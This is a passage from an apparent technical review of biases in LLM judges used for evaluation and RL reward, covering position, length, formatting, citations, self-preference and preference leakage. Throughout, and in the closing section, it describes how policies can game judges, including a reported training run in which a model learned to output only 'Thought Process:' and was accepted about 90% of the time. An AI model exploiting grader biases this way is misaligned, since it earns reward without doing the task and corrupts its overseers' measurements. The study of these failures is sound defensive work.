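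- **GPT-5.4** had the fourth-highest position bias of 21 judges on MT-Bench, at 0.083. Yet it was the only one of eight judges without a clear leaning in *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test on responses that contain advertising. Most of the others favored the second version, and Llama 4 Maverick favored the first.

Ties may have inflated the MT-Bench figures for position bias. If every verdict names a winner, position bias cannot exceed half the flip rate, because each flip shifts only one of a pair's two verdicts. But Llama 3.3 70B's reported bias of 0.057 is more than half of its flip rate of 0.077. This could happen if ties count as a failure of the first place to win. A judge that declares 10% ties would then appear to have a bias of 0.05 even if it ignored order. The contrast for Claude Haiku 4.5 is too large for ties to explain, so a developer needs to measure position bias with the prompt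 and the kind of response that the judge will actually grade.

Pointwise judges score one response at a time, so they can't favor a response for being first or second in a pair, but the order used in their rubric can still affect the result. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rankings from rubrics with a fixed order and rubrics with a balanced order. With GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge in the study, the top-ranked response differed for 21% to 38% of prompts. The shifts in individual scores were small and mostly cancelled out on average, but they were enough to change the winner.

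### What it costs to judge both orders

The usual remedy, which Zheng and colleagues used with GPT-4, is to judge each pair in both orders and count conflicting verdicts as a tie. This doubles the number of calls, so comparing all 28 pairs among eight responses takes 56 calls.

Counting a flipped pair as a tie also discards information. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) notes that the judge picks a different response in each order, so if one response is really better, exactly one of the two verdicts is right. On these pairs, a single call in random order would be right half the time, while a tie is always wrong. If a judge flips on 16% of pairs where one response is better, counting those flips as ties therefore makes it about 8 percentage points less accurate than a single call.

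Soumik found losses of about this size on LLMBar, a benchmark in which one response is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. Judging both orders lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 83.5% to 76.0%. On MT-Bench, where people called 24% of the sampled pairs a tie, judging both orders slightly raised agreement for all five judges.

Random placement avoids the second call. Any one verdict may still depend on order, but over many comparisons each response benefits from the favored place about as often as it suffers from the other. Researchers can also estimate the effect of order and remove it. *DIAL* (2026) builds on models of paired comparison that treat display order as a separate variable. In its simplest form, such a model is:

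P(A wins when shown first) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + b))

s_A and s_B are the judge's ratings of the two responses' quality, and b is its bias towards the response shown first. When b = 0, the formula is the one used to fit a reward model to human choices. Judging pairs in both orders makes it possible to separate b from the difference in quality.

*Will the Judge Flip?* investigates a way to find the affected pairs without judging every pair in both orders. It trains a simple classifier on the judge model's internal activations from the first call to predict whether reversing the order would change the verdict. If this worked reliably, a developer could make the second call only for the pairs that need it.

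### Three ways to measure a preference for length

Verbosity bias is a preference for length beyond what quality warrants. A correlation between length and verdict is not enough to show it, because people often prefer a longer answer for containing more, and a judge that agrees with people will often prefer it too.

Suppose people prefer the longer response in 70 of 100 pairs, and a judge matches them 80% of the time whichever response is longer. The judge picks the longer response in 62 pairs (56 of the 70, plus 6 of the other 30). Its verdicts correlate with length, but its errors do not favor length. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses a measure that makes this distinction:

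length bias = accuracy when people prefer the longer response − accuracy when people prefer the shorter one

The judge in the example scores 0, while a judge that always picked the longer response would score 1. This measure takes human preference as the standard, so it misses any bias that people share with the judge. *AudioJudge* (2025), a study of models that grade speech, notes that people are also prone to verbosity bias. It tested judges on pairs that people had rated equal, and every judge favored the longer response.

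A correlation near zero doesn't rule out bias either. If the longer responses in a benchmark tend to be worse, a fair judge will favor the shorter ones, and a bias towards length can bring the correlation back to zero. This could be hiding a bias in the result from Norman and colleagues, who found correlations below 0.011 for all 21 judges on MT-Bench and suggested that sensitivity to length has fallen substantially since 2023. Their correlations are also surprisingly small, because with about 2,400 pairs, a judge that ignored length would typically show a correlation of around 0.02 in either direction by chance. The calculation may be cancelling part of the effect, perhaps through the way it combines the two orders.

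A more direct test of length bias is to lengthen a response without adding content, then ask the judge to choose between the two versions. Zheng and colleagues (2023) did this with 23 answers containing numbered lists, inserting a reworded copy of each list above the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 8.7%.

Soumik built 50 pairs, each with a short answer and an expanded version of it. The short answers averaged 64 words and the expanded versions 178. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the expansions and was instructed to elaborate without adding facts. Each judge's score is the share of pairs on which it prefers the longer response minus the share on which it prefers the shorter. A judge that picked the longer response in 30 of 50 pairs and the shorter in 10, with 10 ties, would score +0.40.

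Another 25 pairs compare a complete answer with the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. In these pairs the longer response is better, so a judge should choose it. The table shows both results alongside the correlations from Norman and colleagues for the same five judges.

| Judge | Correlation with length, MT-Bench | Score on padded pairs | Chose the complete answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 | 88% |
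| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 | 100% |

The correlation does not show the difference between Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4. But with 50 pairs, each score has a margin of error of up to about 0.28 either way. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro show a clear preference, while the results for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are consistent with no preference.

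The verdict may also depend on the kind of padding. Soumik did not check whether people preferred the expanded versions, and some readers may find an elaborated 178-word answer more useful than a 64-word one. Zhao, Wang and Chen used padding that added no substance, and the shorter response won 99.8% of comparisons judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6, 99.5% by GPT-5.5 and 92.2% by DeepSeek V4-Flash. Those judges are newer than Soumik's, so we can't tell from these two studies whether better models or cruder padding explain the different results.

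The third approach estimates the effect of length by regression and removes it. Dubois and colleagues introduced it in 2024 as length-controlled AlpacaEval. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's responses with those of a fixed baseline model. The regression predicts the judge's choice between model m and baseline b on prompt x:

P(m beats b) = σ((θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x)

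The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns the sum into a probability. The θ terms are the models' overall quality. ΔL is the difference in length between the two responses, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the judge's sensitivity to length. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference counts for little more than a large one. The last term accounts for differences in prompt difficulty (γ_x) that favor one model over the other.

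Researchers calculate the length-controlled win rate by setting the length term to zero, recomputing the probabilities and averaging them over all prompts. If two models are equally good but the length term is 0.6 on every prompt, the ordinary win rate is about 65% and the corrected one is 50%. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), a benchmark of unnecessary length, reports that the correction brought AlpacaEval's results closer to the rankings in Chatbot Arena.

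The same source describes later work which found that longer responses win mainly because they carry more information, so removing the effect of length may also remove credit for useful content. That work's alternative, AdapAlpaca, compares each response with a reference answer of similar length.

In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, judges grading answers about images also tended to favor the more informative answer, even when the image contradicted it. Their accuracy exceeded 65% when the image contradicted the more informative answer in 32% of the test pairs, but fell to slightly above random guessing when that share rose to 50%. Judges may favor long responses because they look informative. If so, correcting for word count alone would not remove the cause of the bias.

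### Markdown, citations and claims of authority

In Soumik's study, formatting had a larger effect than either order or length. Each of the 50 pairs had the same content in two versions, one in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) and one in plain prose, and each judge saw every pair in both orders. A positive score means the judge favored markdown. The author and a volunteer also chose between the versions in 30 of the pairs.

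| Judge | Markdown score, 50 pairs | Chose markdown, 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 53% |
| Two people | | 57% |

The two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, so the choice seems largely a matter of taste. Four of the five judges were much more consistent in their preference. It was strongest for mathematics and factual questions, where Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time, and weakest for creative writing, where its score was zero. Soumik accepts that headings and lists may make technical answers easier to read, but a check with two people and 30 pairs is too small to establish how much of the preference on technical questions is justified.

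Citations have a similar effect. Zhao, Wang and Chen took answers to HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one article, and added source titles and a block of citations to one copy of each answer without changing its substance. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 preferred the cited copy in 85.8% of comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 47.2%. Nearly all the other verdicts were ties.

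The researchers then added parts of the citation block separately. Answers with only source titles added won 58.8% of comparisons judged by GPT-5.5, 28.2% by Claude and 9.5% by DeepSeek. Answers with only the quoted evidence added, without its source labels, never won. This suggests that the judges respond mainly to the appearance of authority. The effect is large enough to change a ranking of systems. In a small tournament judged by GPT-5.5, a system that gave full answers scored 66.6% without citations and 98.2% with them.

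A claim that an answer is popular may also influence a judge. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tests this by adding a sentence to the judge's prompt claiming that 90% of people believe one of the answers is better. A policy cannot edit that part of the prompt, so it could make such a claim only in its own response. The effect of a confident tone is harder to assess, because neither Soumik nor Zhao, Wang and Chen varied how confident a response sounds while keeping its content fixed.

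### Telling judges to ignore the cues

Zhao, Wang and Chen used the increasingly strict prompts described earlier to try to suppress the preference for citations. They tested two sets of 100 pairs, one with nearly equal responses and one in which a response had a missing or weakened step. In both sets, the weaker response had the citations. Each cell gives the figures for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash, in that order.

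| Instruction to the judge | Cited response wins, nearly equal pairs | Complete response wins, pairs with a real gap |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better response | 50.5 / 10.0 / 24.5% | 100 / 100 / 99.5% |
| Do not prefer a response merely because it looks cited | 0 / 0 / 0% | 100 / 97.5 / 96.5% |
| Ignore citations, length and polish unless they add substance | 0 / 0 / 0% | 99.0 / 91.0 / 82.5% |
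| Judge correctness first, then completeness of support | 0 / 0 / 0% | 99.0 / 71.5 / 79.0% |
| Call a tie if both final answers are correct | 0 / 0 / 0% | 2.0 / 11.0 / 15.0% |

The mild warning in the second row eliminated wins for the cited response on nearly equal pairs and did little harm elsewhere. Stricter prompts did not improve this measure further. The collapse in the last row is unsurprising, since that prompt tells the judge to disregard missing steps. The fourth row is more worrying because Claude still called a tie in 28.5% of comparisons, even though the prompt explicitly allows completeness to break a tie.

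Even without a warning, the complete response beat the cited but incomplete one almost every time. For these judges, citations seem to decide close comparisons but rarely to outweigh a visible gap in quality.

The study also tested a two-step method called TRACE. In the first call, the judge model reduces both responses to records with a fixed format, which list their answers, supporting facts, reasoning and gaps and leave out the source labels. In the second, it compares the records. With TRACE, the three judges chose the complete response in 97% to 100% of comparisons. However, TRACE costs more than five times as much as a single call, about $19 to $22 per 1,000 comparisons with GPT-5.5. The first call may also do much of the grading, because it lists missing support.

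Soumik compared eight remedies with a minimal prompt on MT-Bench and LLMBar, and reported four of them in detail:

- judging both orders and calling conflicts a tie;
- scoring each response on a five-part rubric before the verdict;
- reasoning step by step before the verdict;
- a combination of all three, which takes two calls.

The runs date from April to June 2025. Each cell below gives agreement with the human label, first on 400 MT-Bench pairs and then on about 200 LLMBar pairs. The MT-Bench figures are lower than those in earlier comparisons because they include pairs that people rated as ties.

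| Judge | Minimal prompt | Both orders | Rubric | Reasoning first | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 / 83.5% | 66.7 / 76.0% | 66.0 / 84.0% | 66.2 / 83.5% | 65.5 / 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 / 74.0% | 58.8 / 70.0% | 60.0 / 74.0% | 65.2 / 87.0% | 69.5 / 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 / 73.4% | 66.5 / 62.3% | 64.0 / 71.9% | 65.4 / 76.4% | 65.7 / 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 / 66.5% | 68.0 / 60.0% | 67.2 / 58.5% | 66.0 / 70.5% | 69.5 / 53.5% |
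| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 / 80.0% | 68.2 / 78.5% | 65.5 / 82.0% | 65.5 / 83.0% | 71.0 / 81.0% |

On MT-Bench, the combination gave the largest gains, 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both remain statistically significant after correcting for 20 comparisons. Claude's gain from reasoning first stays significant under only one of the study's two tests. No remedy had a significant effect on MT-Bench for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o, although the sample of 400 was too small to detect improvements of less than about 4 or 5 points.

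The combination lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on LLMBar by 13 points. Having the judge reason first was safer, because it did not reduce agreement for any judge on either benchmark, and it needed only one call. It also reduced the preference for markdown, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.

Higher agreement with people did not mean less bias. The combined remedy increased the preference for padded responses in four of the five judges. GPT-4o's score rose from −0.04 to +0.28 and Claude Sonnet 4's from −0.12 to +0.14. Claude's preference for markdown also rose slightly, to 0.73. The samples are small, but the pattern is plausible. If MT-Bench voters liked fuller answers, a judge could match their votes more often by favoring length. A developer who chooses a prompt by agreement rate alone could therefore select a judge that is easier to exploit.

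### What a policy can control

The policy controls the length and formatting of its response, but not where the response appears in the judge's prompt. This suggests that position bias mostly adds noise to training, while the policy can learn to exploit a preference for length or formatting.

The formula for display order supports the first half of the argument when pairs are judged in random order. If one response is better by one unit (s_A − s_B = 1), a judge with no position bias picks it 73% of the time. *BayesJudge* estimates a position bias of 2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. If the paper's scale matches the formula's, a judge with that bias picks the better response 97% of the time in the favored position and 21% in the other, or 59% on average. Training on these verdicts still favors the better response, but the signal is much weaker.

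A fixed order can instead leave GRPO without a training signal. Suppose each of eight responses is compared with the same equally good reference answer and shown in the favored position. Each response then wins about 91% of the time. If the verdicts are independent, all eight win in about 48% of groups, and GRPO learns nothing from those groups because every response gets the same reward.

The argument is weaker when order interacts with something the policy writes. Zhao, Wang and Chen found that order had no effect when the responses were identical and plain, but had some effect once one response carried citations. A fixed rubric order could also matter. If the judge is consistently lenient on criteria at a certain position, meeting those criteria adds less to the policy's reward, even though the policy doesn't control the order. Shuffling the criteria would keep the leniency from always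 falling on the same ones.

A judge's preference for one format can produce a consistent reward. Suppose a judge compares every pair among eight equally good responses, four in markdown and four in prose. It always prefers markdown and calls a tie when the formats match. If each response's reward is its share of wins, with a tie counting as half a win, each markdown response gets 0.79 and each prose response gets 0.21. GRPO rescales these rewards to advantages of +0.94 and −0.94, the same as four correct and four wrong answers would get. Markdown gets the same advantage on the next prompt, so the errors accumulate.

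The judge should then affect what the policy learns. Gemini 2.5 Pro would reward markdown and elaboration, while GPT-5.5 would reward citations and penalize empty padding. This prediction comes from pairwise tests on existing responses. The preferences may be weaker with pointwise rewards, which many training runs use. A direct test would train copies of one policy against judges with different measured biases, show the judges responses in random order, and track length, markdown and citations in the policies' responses. If the argument is right, those features will move towards each judge's preferences, and judges that differ only in position bias will produce similar policies at different speeds.

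## Do judges favour text that they or related models wrote?

Most recent studies find that judges rate text from their own model, or a related one, higher than other judges do. Self-preference is the part of this gap that the quality of the text doesn't justify. It is harder to measure than length bias, because researchers can pad an answer without changing its content, but a different model would write a different answer.

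### How much of the preference is earned

Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's and picks its own in 65% of pairs. That could be bias, or the judge's model could simply write better answers. If experts pick the same model's answers in 58% of the pairs, the excess is 7 percentage points. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, define bias as this difference and show that it combines two kinds of error:

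excess = undeserved wins − missed wins (each as a share of all pairs)

In 100 pairs, experts might prefer the judge's own answer in 58, while the judge picks it in 50 of those 58 and in 15 of the other 42. The judge then picks its own answer 65 times, 7 more than the experts do, and makes 23 errors (8 missed and 15 undeserved wins). A judge that picked its own answer in all 58 and in 7 of the other 42 would have the same excess but make only 7 errors.

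Ordinary mistakes can also make a judge pick its own model's answers more often than experts do. Suppose a judge agrees with the experts on 80% of pairs, whichever model wrote the better answer. If experts prefer its model's answers in only 30% of pairs, the judge picks them in 38% (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 70), an excess of 8 points. If experts prefer them in 58%, the judge picks them in about 55%, which is 3 points less often than the experts. A weak model that makes many grading errors can therefore appear biased towards its own answers when it isn't.

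### When the judge prefers its own wrong answer

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) did not need expert opinion because it used tasks with gold labels: mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and short programs (MBPP+). Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compared their own answers with those of seven other models, with each pair shown in both orders. To separate justified from harmful self-preference, the researchers looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

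Models that solved more problems also judged more accurately, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three tasks. They picked their own answers more often too, usually when those answers were correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer on MATH500, that answer was the correct one 96.6% of the time.

But when Qwen2.5-72B's answer was wrong and the other answer was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU. The rates of justified and harmful self-preference can both be high because a strong model's answer is rarely the wrong one. Suppose a model judges 1,000 pairs in which only one answer is right, and its own is right in 960. If it picks its own answer in all 960 and in 34 of the other 40, then 96.6% of its self-picks are justified, but it also picks its own answer in 85% of the cases where that answer is wrong.

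This doesn't show that the judge favors its own text, because a model that got a problem wrong may be unable to recognize the right answer, whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg and colleagues tested for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The table gives some of their results. The excess is how much more often, on average, the judge voted for its own wrong answer than for the substitute.

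| Judge | Task | Voted for its own wrong answer | Excess over another model's wrong answer | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | +19.3 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 | 58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MATH500 | 21.4% | −3.8 | 50 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | −22.8 | 104 |

On average across the study's datasets and models, this control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The remaining 10.4% is concentrated in certain judges, especially larger Qwen models. A substitute answer could be less persuasive than the judge's own, but the results were similar when the researchers used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer, or only models of similar ability.

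The two studies also differ on whether reasoning helps. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before the verdict, and that models trained to reason at length did so least often. Roytburg and colleagues tested step-by-step reasoning with their control and found that it had an inconsistent effect and seemed to increase self-preference in Qwen judges. Reasoning may mainly help a judge solve the problem, which would reduce its errors on other models' answers as well as its own.

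### Measurements on models from 2026

For open-ended work there is often no gold label, so researchers compare how different judges treat the same text. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without seeing who had written them. The measure of self-preference is:

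rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the author's own judge

A positive value means the judge put its own answer closer to first place than the other judges did. The average was 1.22 places. The two middle columns below are calculated from the published win rates and average ranks, so they can differ slightly from the reported bias.

| Judge | Picked its own answer over a rival's | Average rank from other judges | Average rank from itself | Reported rank bias |
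|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 4.7 | 1.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 3.6 | 1.4 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 4.1 | 2.8 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 30.2% | 6.6 | 5.9 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 4.7 | 4.0 | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 4.5 | 3.8 | +0.65 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.8% | 7.0 | 6.7 | +0.32 |

How often a judge picks its own answers does not by itself show whether it favours them. Claude Opus 5 almost always picked its own answers, but the other judges also ranked them highest. Qwen3.5 122B usually ranked its own answers below its rivals', but still placed them higher than the other judges did.

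A model's rank bias can't exceed the gap between first place and the average rank the other judges give it. They put Claude Opus 5 at about 2.0, so its rank bias could not have been higher than about 1.0. The paper treats its score of 0.97 as moderate self-preference, but that is close to the maximum possible. At the bottom of the table, a judge that ranks less consistently will move weak answers, including its own, towards the middle, so part of the Qwen figures may be noise.

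A judge's scores and ranks can also give opposite results on self-preference. Compared with the other judges, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale but ranked them more than two places higher. It probably scored strictly overall, but less strictly on its own answers.

The effect persisted under several changes to the test. Without the five-part rubric, the average bias was 1.26 places. In simulated consultations with patients, it was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62. But the doctors' review of the answers was incomplete, so judges were compared only with each other. GPT-5.6 Sol would show the same bias if it were right about what makes a good medical answer and the other seven judges were wrong.

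Judges also favored answers from related models. Each family in the study had two models, and judges ranked their family's two answers an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Together with the 1.22 figure, this implies that a judge ranked its own answers about 1.4 places higher than judges from other families did, and those of the other model in its family about 1.2 places higher. Replacing a judge with the other model in its family would therefore remove little of the bias.

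*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured family preference in four older open-weight families, using 9,312 pairwise verdicts, and showed that answer quality can easily distort the result. With Qwen judges, Qwen's answers had a win rate of 62.0% (counting a tie as half) and other families' answers 46.0%, a gap of 16 points. For Yi, whose answers were weaker, the gap was −0.4 points. But when the researchers compared different judges on the same answers, Qwen and Yi had the same bias.

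| Family that wrote the answer | Wins from judges of the same family | Wins from judges of other families | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | +8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | +7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | +3.4 |

Controlling for quality with human verdicts did not reduce the effect, although the two annotators agreed only moderately (kappa 0.48). Position bias may be hiding some of the effect, because reversing the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, and those pairs count as ties.

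Some tests do not find that judges favour their own model family. In Soumik's smaller set of 50 pairs, judges choosing between Gemini's and Claude's answers did not consistently prefer those from their own family. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma-4B overrated itself by nearly 11 points on HealthBench, while Llama judges showed no strong effect. The bias was comparatively low on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify.

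### Recognition, familiarity and shared mistakes

An early explanation for self-preference was that judges recognize their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models better at identifying their own summaries also preferred them more strongly. This correlation doesn't show that recognition causes the preference, since a distinctive style could make text both easier to identify and more appealing to the model that wrote it.

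Later results are evidence against recognition as the main cause of this bias. When Ansari and colleagues showed judges the name of each answer's author, the average bias fell slightly, by 0.09 places. When Roytburg and colleagues reran the summary experiment with their control, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less than those of other models.

Familiarity is a more plausible cause. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it, and perplexity summarizes how well it predicted a text of N tokens:

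perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) found that judges rated low-perplexity responses more highly than people did. Lower perplexity means the text is closer to what the model itself would have written. A text has a perplexity of 2 if the model gave every token a probability of one half, and 4 if it gave each a quarter.

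Awuni and colleagues found the same pattern across families. Their judges assigned an average log-probability per token of −0.69 to text from their own family and −1.38 to other text (perplexities of about 2 and 4). In a regression that controlled for quality, length and style, text from the judge's own family had 35% higher odds of winning. Adding the difference in log-probability as a control reduced this to 12%. Something else could make a text both predictable and appealing, so this result doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference. A direct test would change how predictable a response is while keeping its quality the same.

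The third possibility is that judge and author make the same mistakes. If a model has wrongly learned that a drug is safe in pregnancy, it may write this in an answer and then accept it as the judge. A sibling trained on similar data may do the same. This can happen even if the judge doesn't recognize the text or find its style familiar. The control used by Roytburg and colleagues removes much of this effect by subtracting the judge's errors on other models' wrong answers. Whether such errors count as self-preference is partly a matter of definition. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes the cause of any remaining bias as unsettled.

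### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model from another family if that model was trained on the judge's output. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers, then had the three models that wrote the answers judge the students against one another.

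For each pair of students, they compared the win rate that a student got from its own teacher (W_own) with its average win rate from the two teachers (W_avg):

leakage score = (W_own − W_avg) / W_avg, averaged over the two students

If each student wins 60% of comparisons judged by its own teacher and 40% of those judged by the other, the score is 20%. With Mistral-7B as the student, the average score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. GPT-4o and Llama could still both be biased, because if they prefer the same style, each will favour the other's student as much as its own and the score will be about zero.

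The researchers then varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data.

| Relation between data writer and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had trained on the judge's output (same prompts / new prompts) | 19.3% / 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the second row, the preference persisted through an intermediate model. This matters in practice because a developer could train on data from a model that had learned from the judge's output and have no way of knowing. Leakage also rose with the share of the teacher's text in the training data, and there was no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

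The judges were no better than chance at recognizing their students' answers, but a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4% of the time, so the text did carry traces of the teacher. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage score for GPT-4o and a newer Gemini judge from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting cut it to 9.8%. Preference leakage is therefore related to the biases in the previous section, because a student can pick up its teacher's formatting habits and then score higher for them.

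Telling GPT-4 to avoid the bias didn't help. On pairs with human labels, its tendency to err in favor of its students was 17.8 points without the instruction and 18.3 with it. Correcting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced the bias to 7.3 points.

### When the policy and the judge are the same model

In self-rewarding training, one model writes and grades the responses. The judge can be a frozen copy of the policy or change along with it. The method is attractive because it needs no other model, and because better solvers tend to be better judges, so the grading might improve during training.

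A judge's general preference for its own text does little harm in GRPO training. Every response in a group comes from the same policy, so an equal bonus for all of them cancels out, like any constant grading error. Self-preference therefore distorts comparisons between different models more than it distorts GRPO training. The harmful errors are those that differ between responses in the same group.

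The clearest case is a mistake that the judge shares with the policy. Suppose six of eight responses contain the same misconception and two are correct. A judge that shares the misconception and has no reference answer accepts the six and rejects the two. Each wrong response then has an advantage of +0.54 and each correct one −1.62, so training suppresses the right answer. An accurate judge would give the correct responses +1.62 and the wrong ones −0.54. The policy receives the same reward whether the judge accepted the errors out of self-preference or because it couldn't solve the problem. Most of the effect that Roytburg and colleagues attribute to poor judging would therefore still be an error in the reward.

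A judge's preference for familiar text could narrow the range of responses the policy writes. If the judge prefers low-perplexity text and is the same model as the policy, it gives extra reward to the responses the policy was already most likely to produce, and training makes them more likely still. An unusual solution would have to be enough better to outweigh that preference. This is a prediction from the preference tests above, which used finished text and did not train a policy with itself as the judge.

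The closest training result comes from Li, Sun and colleagues, who trained some students to copy a teacher's answers and others to learn from the teacher's choices between pairs of responses, using direct preference optimization. The leakage score was 23.6% for copying and 5.2% for learning from choices. Training on a judge's rewards therefore seems to pass on much less of its taste than training on its text. But the set of choices in this study was fixed, whereas in GRPO the judge grades new responses throughout training, so its preferences have more opportunity to accumulate.

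Giving the judge a reference answer protects against many of the mistakes it shares with the policy, because the judge no longer has to solve the problem itself. For open-ended work, the developer needs gold labels from outside the model family to tell whether the grading is improving or the judge and policy are just agreeing more. Final tests also need a different judge from the one that supplied the reward.

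### Judges from other families

Using a judge from another model family removes the most direct form of self-preference, but the new judge also has to be good at the task. A weaker judge may have no preference for the policy's text and still accept more of its wrong answers. If two candidate judges are about equally accurate on gold labels, choosing the one unrelated to the policy has no downside.

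Averaging scores across a panel reduces the effect of any one judge's bias. If one judge in a panel of four favors a family by 7.6 points and the others are neutral, the bias in the average is 1.9 points. For a benchmark that compares many models, a panel can include one judge from each family, so that every candidate has one judge from its own family. A training run has only one policy to grade, so its developer can leave that policy's family out of the panel.

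The choice of panel can change results considerably. Awuni and colleagues found that adding a family tie between one judge and one candidate changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a balanced panel. Some of those changes probably come from position bias and chance, because their judges were so sensitive to order. Another drawback is that a panel of three triples the number of grades needed, from 9,632 in the earlier example to 28,896.

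The main limit of using a panel of judges from different families is that they also share errors. Suppose each of three judges accepts 10% of wrong answers. If their errors are independent, a majority vote accepts only 2.8%. But if half of each judge's errors are on answers that fool all three, the majority accepts about 5.8%. Requiring all three to agree lowers this only to 5.0%, and would reject 27% of correct answers if each judge independently rejected 10% of them. Training would then favor the kinds of wrong answer that fool the whole panel.

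There is evidence that different judges share errors. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) notes that combining judges reduces random variation but not the biases they share. In its data, judges' ratings of a response's verbosity correlated at 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human raters. The preference for markdown that Soumik found appeared in judges from Google, Anthropic and Meta, so a panel drawn from those three companies would also reward markdown.

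Judges from different model families may also not be independent, because one company may have trained its model on another's output. A developer can check by collecting answers known to be wrong from gold labels, then counting how many each judge accepts and how many all of them accept. If three judges each accept 10% of these answers and all three accept the same 8%, the panel uses more compute than a single judge but adds very little protection.

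## Why are responses that contain no answer marked correct?

Zhao and colleagues discovered this failure when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge and a reference answer in the judge's prompt. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only phrases that normally come before an answer, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:".

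The researchers then gave the trained policy about 5,000 new questions. It responded to 94.26% of them with "Thought Process:" and nothing more, and to another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted about 90% of the responses. At that rate, an empty phrase earns an average reward of about 0.9, which is more than real attempts earn unless the judge accepts over 90% of them.

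Training included a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but it was too weak to prevent the collapse. The researchers set the penalty to 0.01 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of distance from the starting model. If a policy always gives the same response, this divergence equals −ln p, where p is the starting model's probability of giving that response. If the software subtracts the penalty directly from the reward, then always giving a response that the starting model gave once in a million times lowers the reward by only 0.01 × 13.8, or about 0.14.

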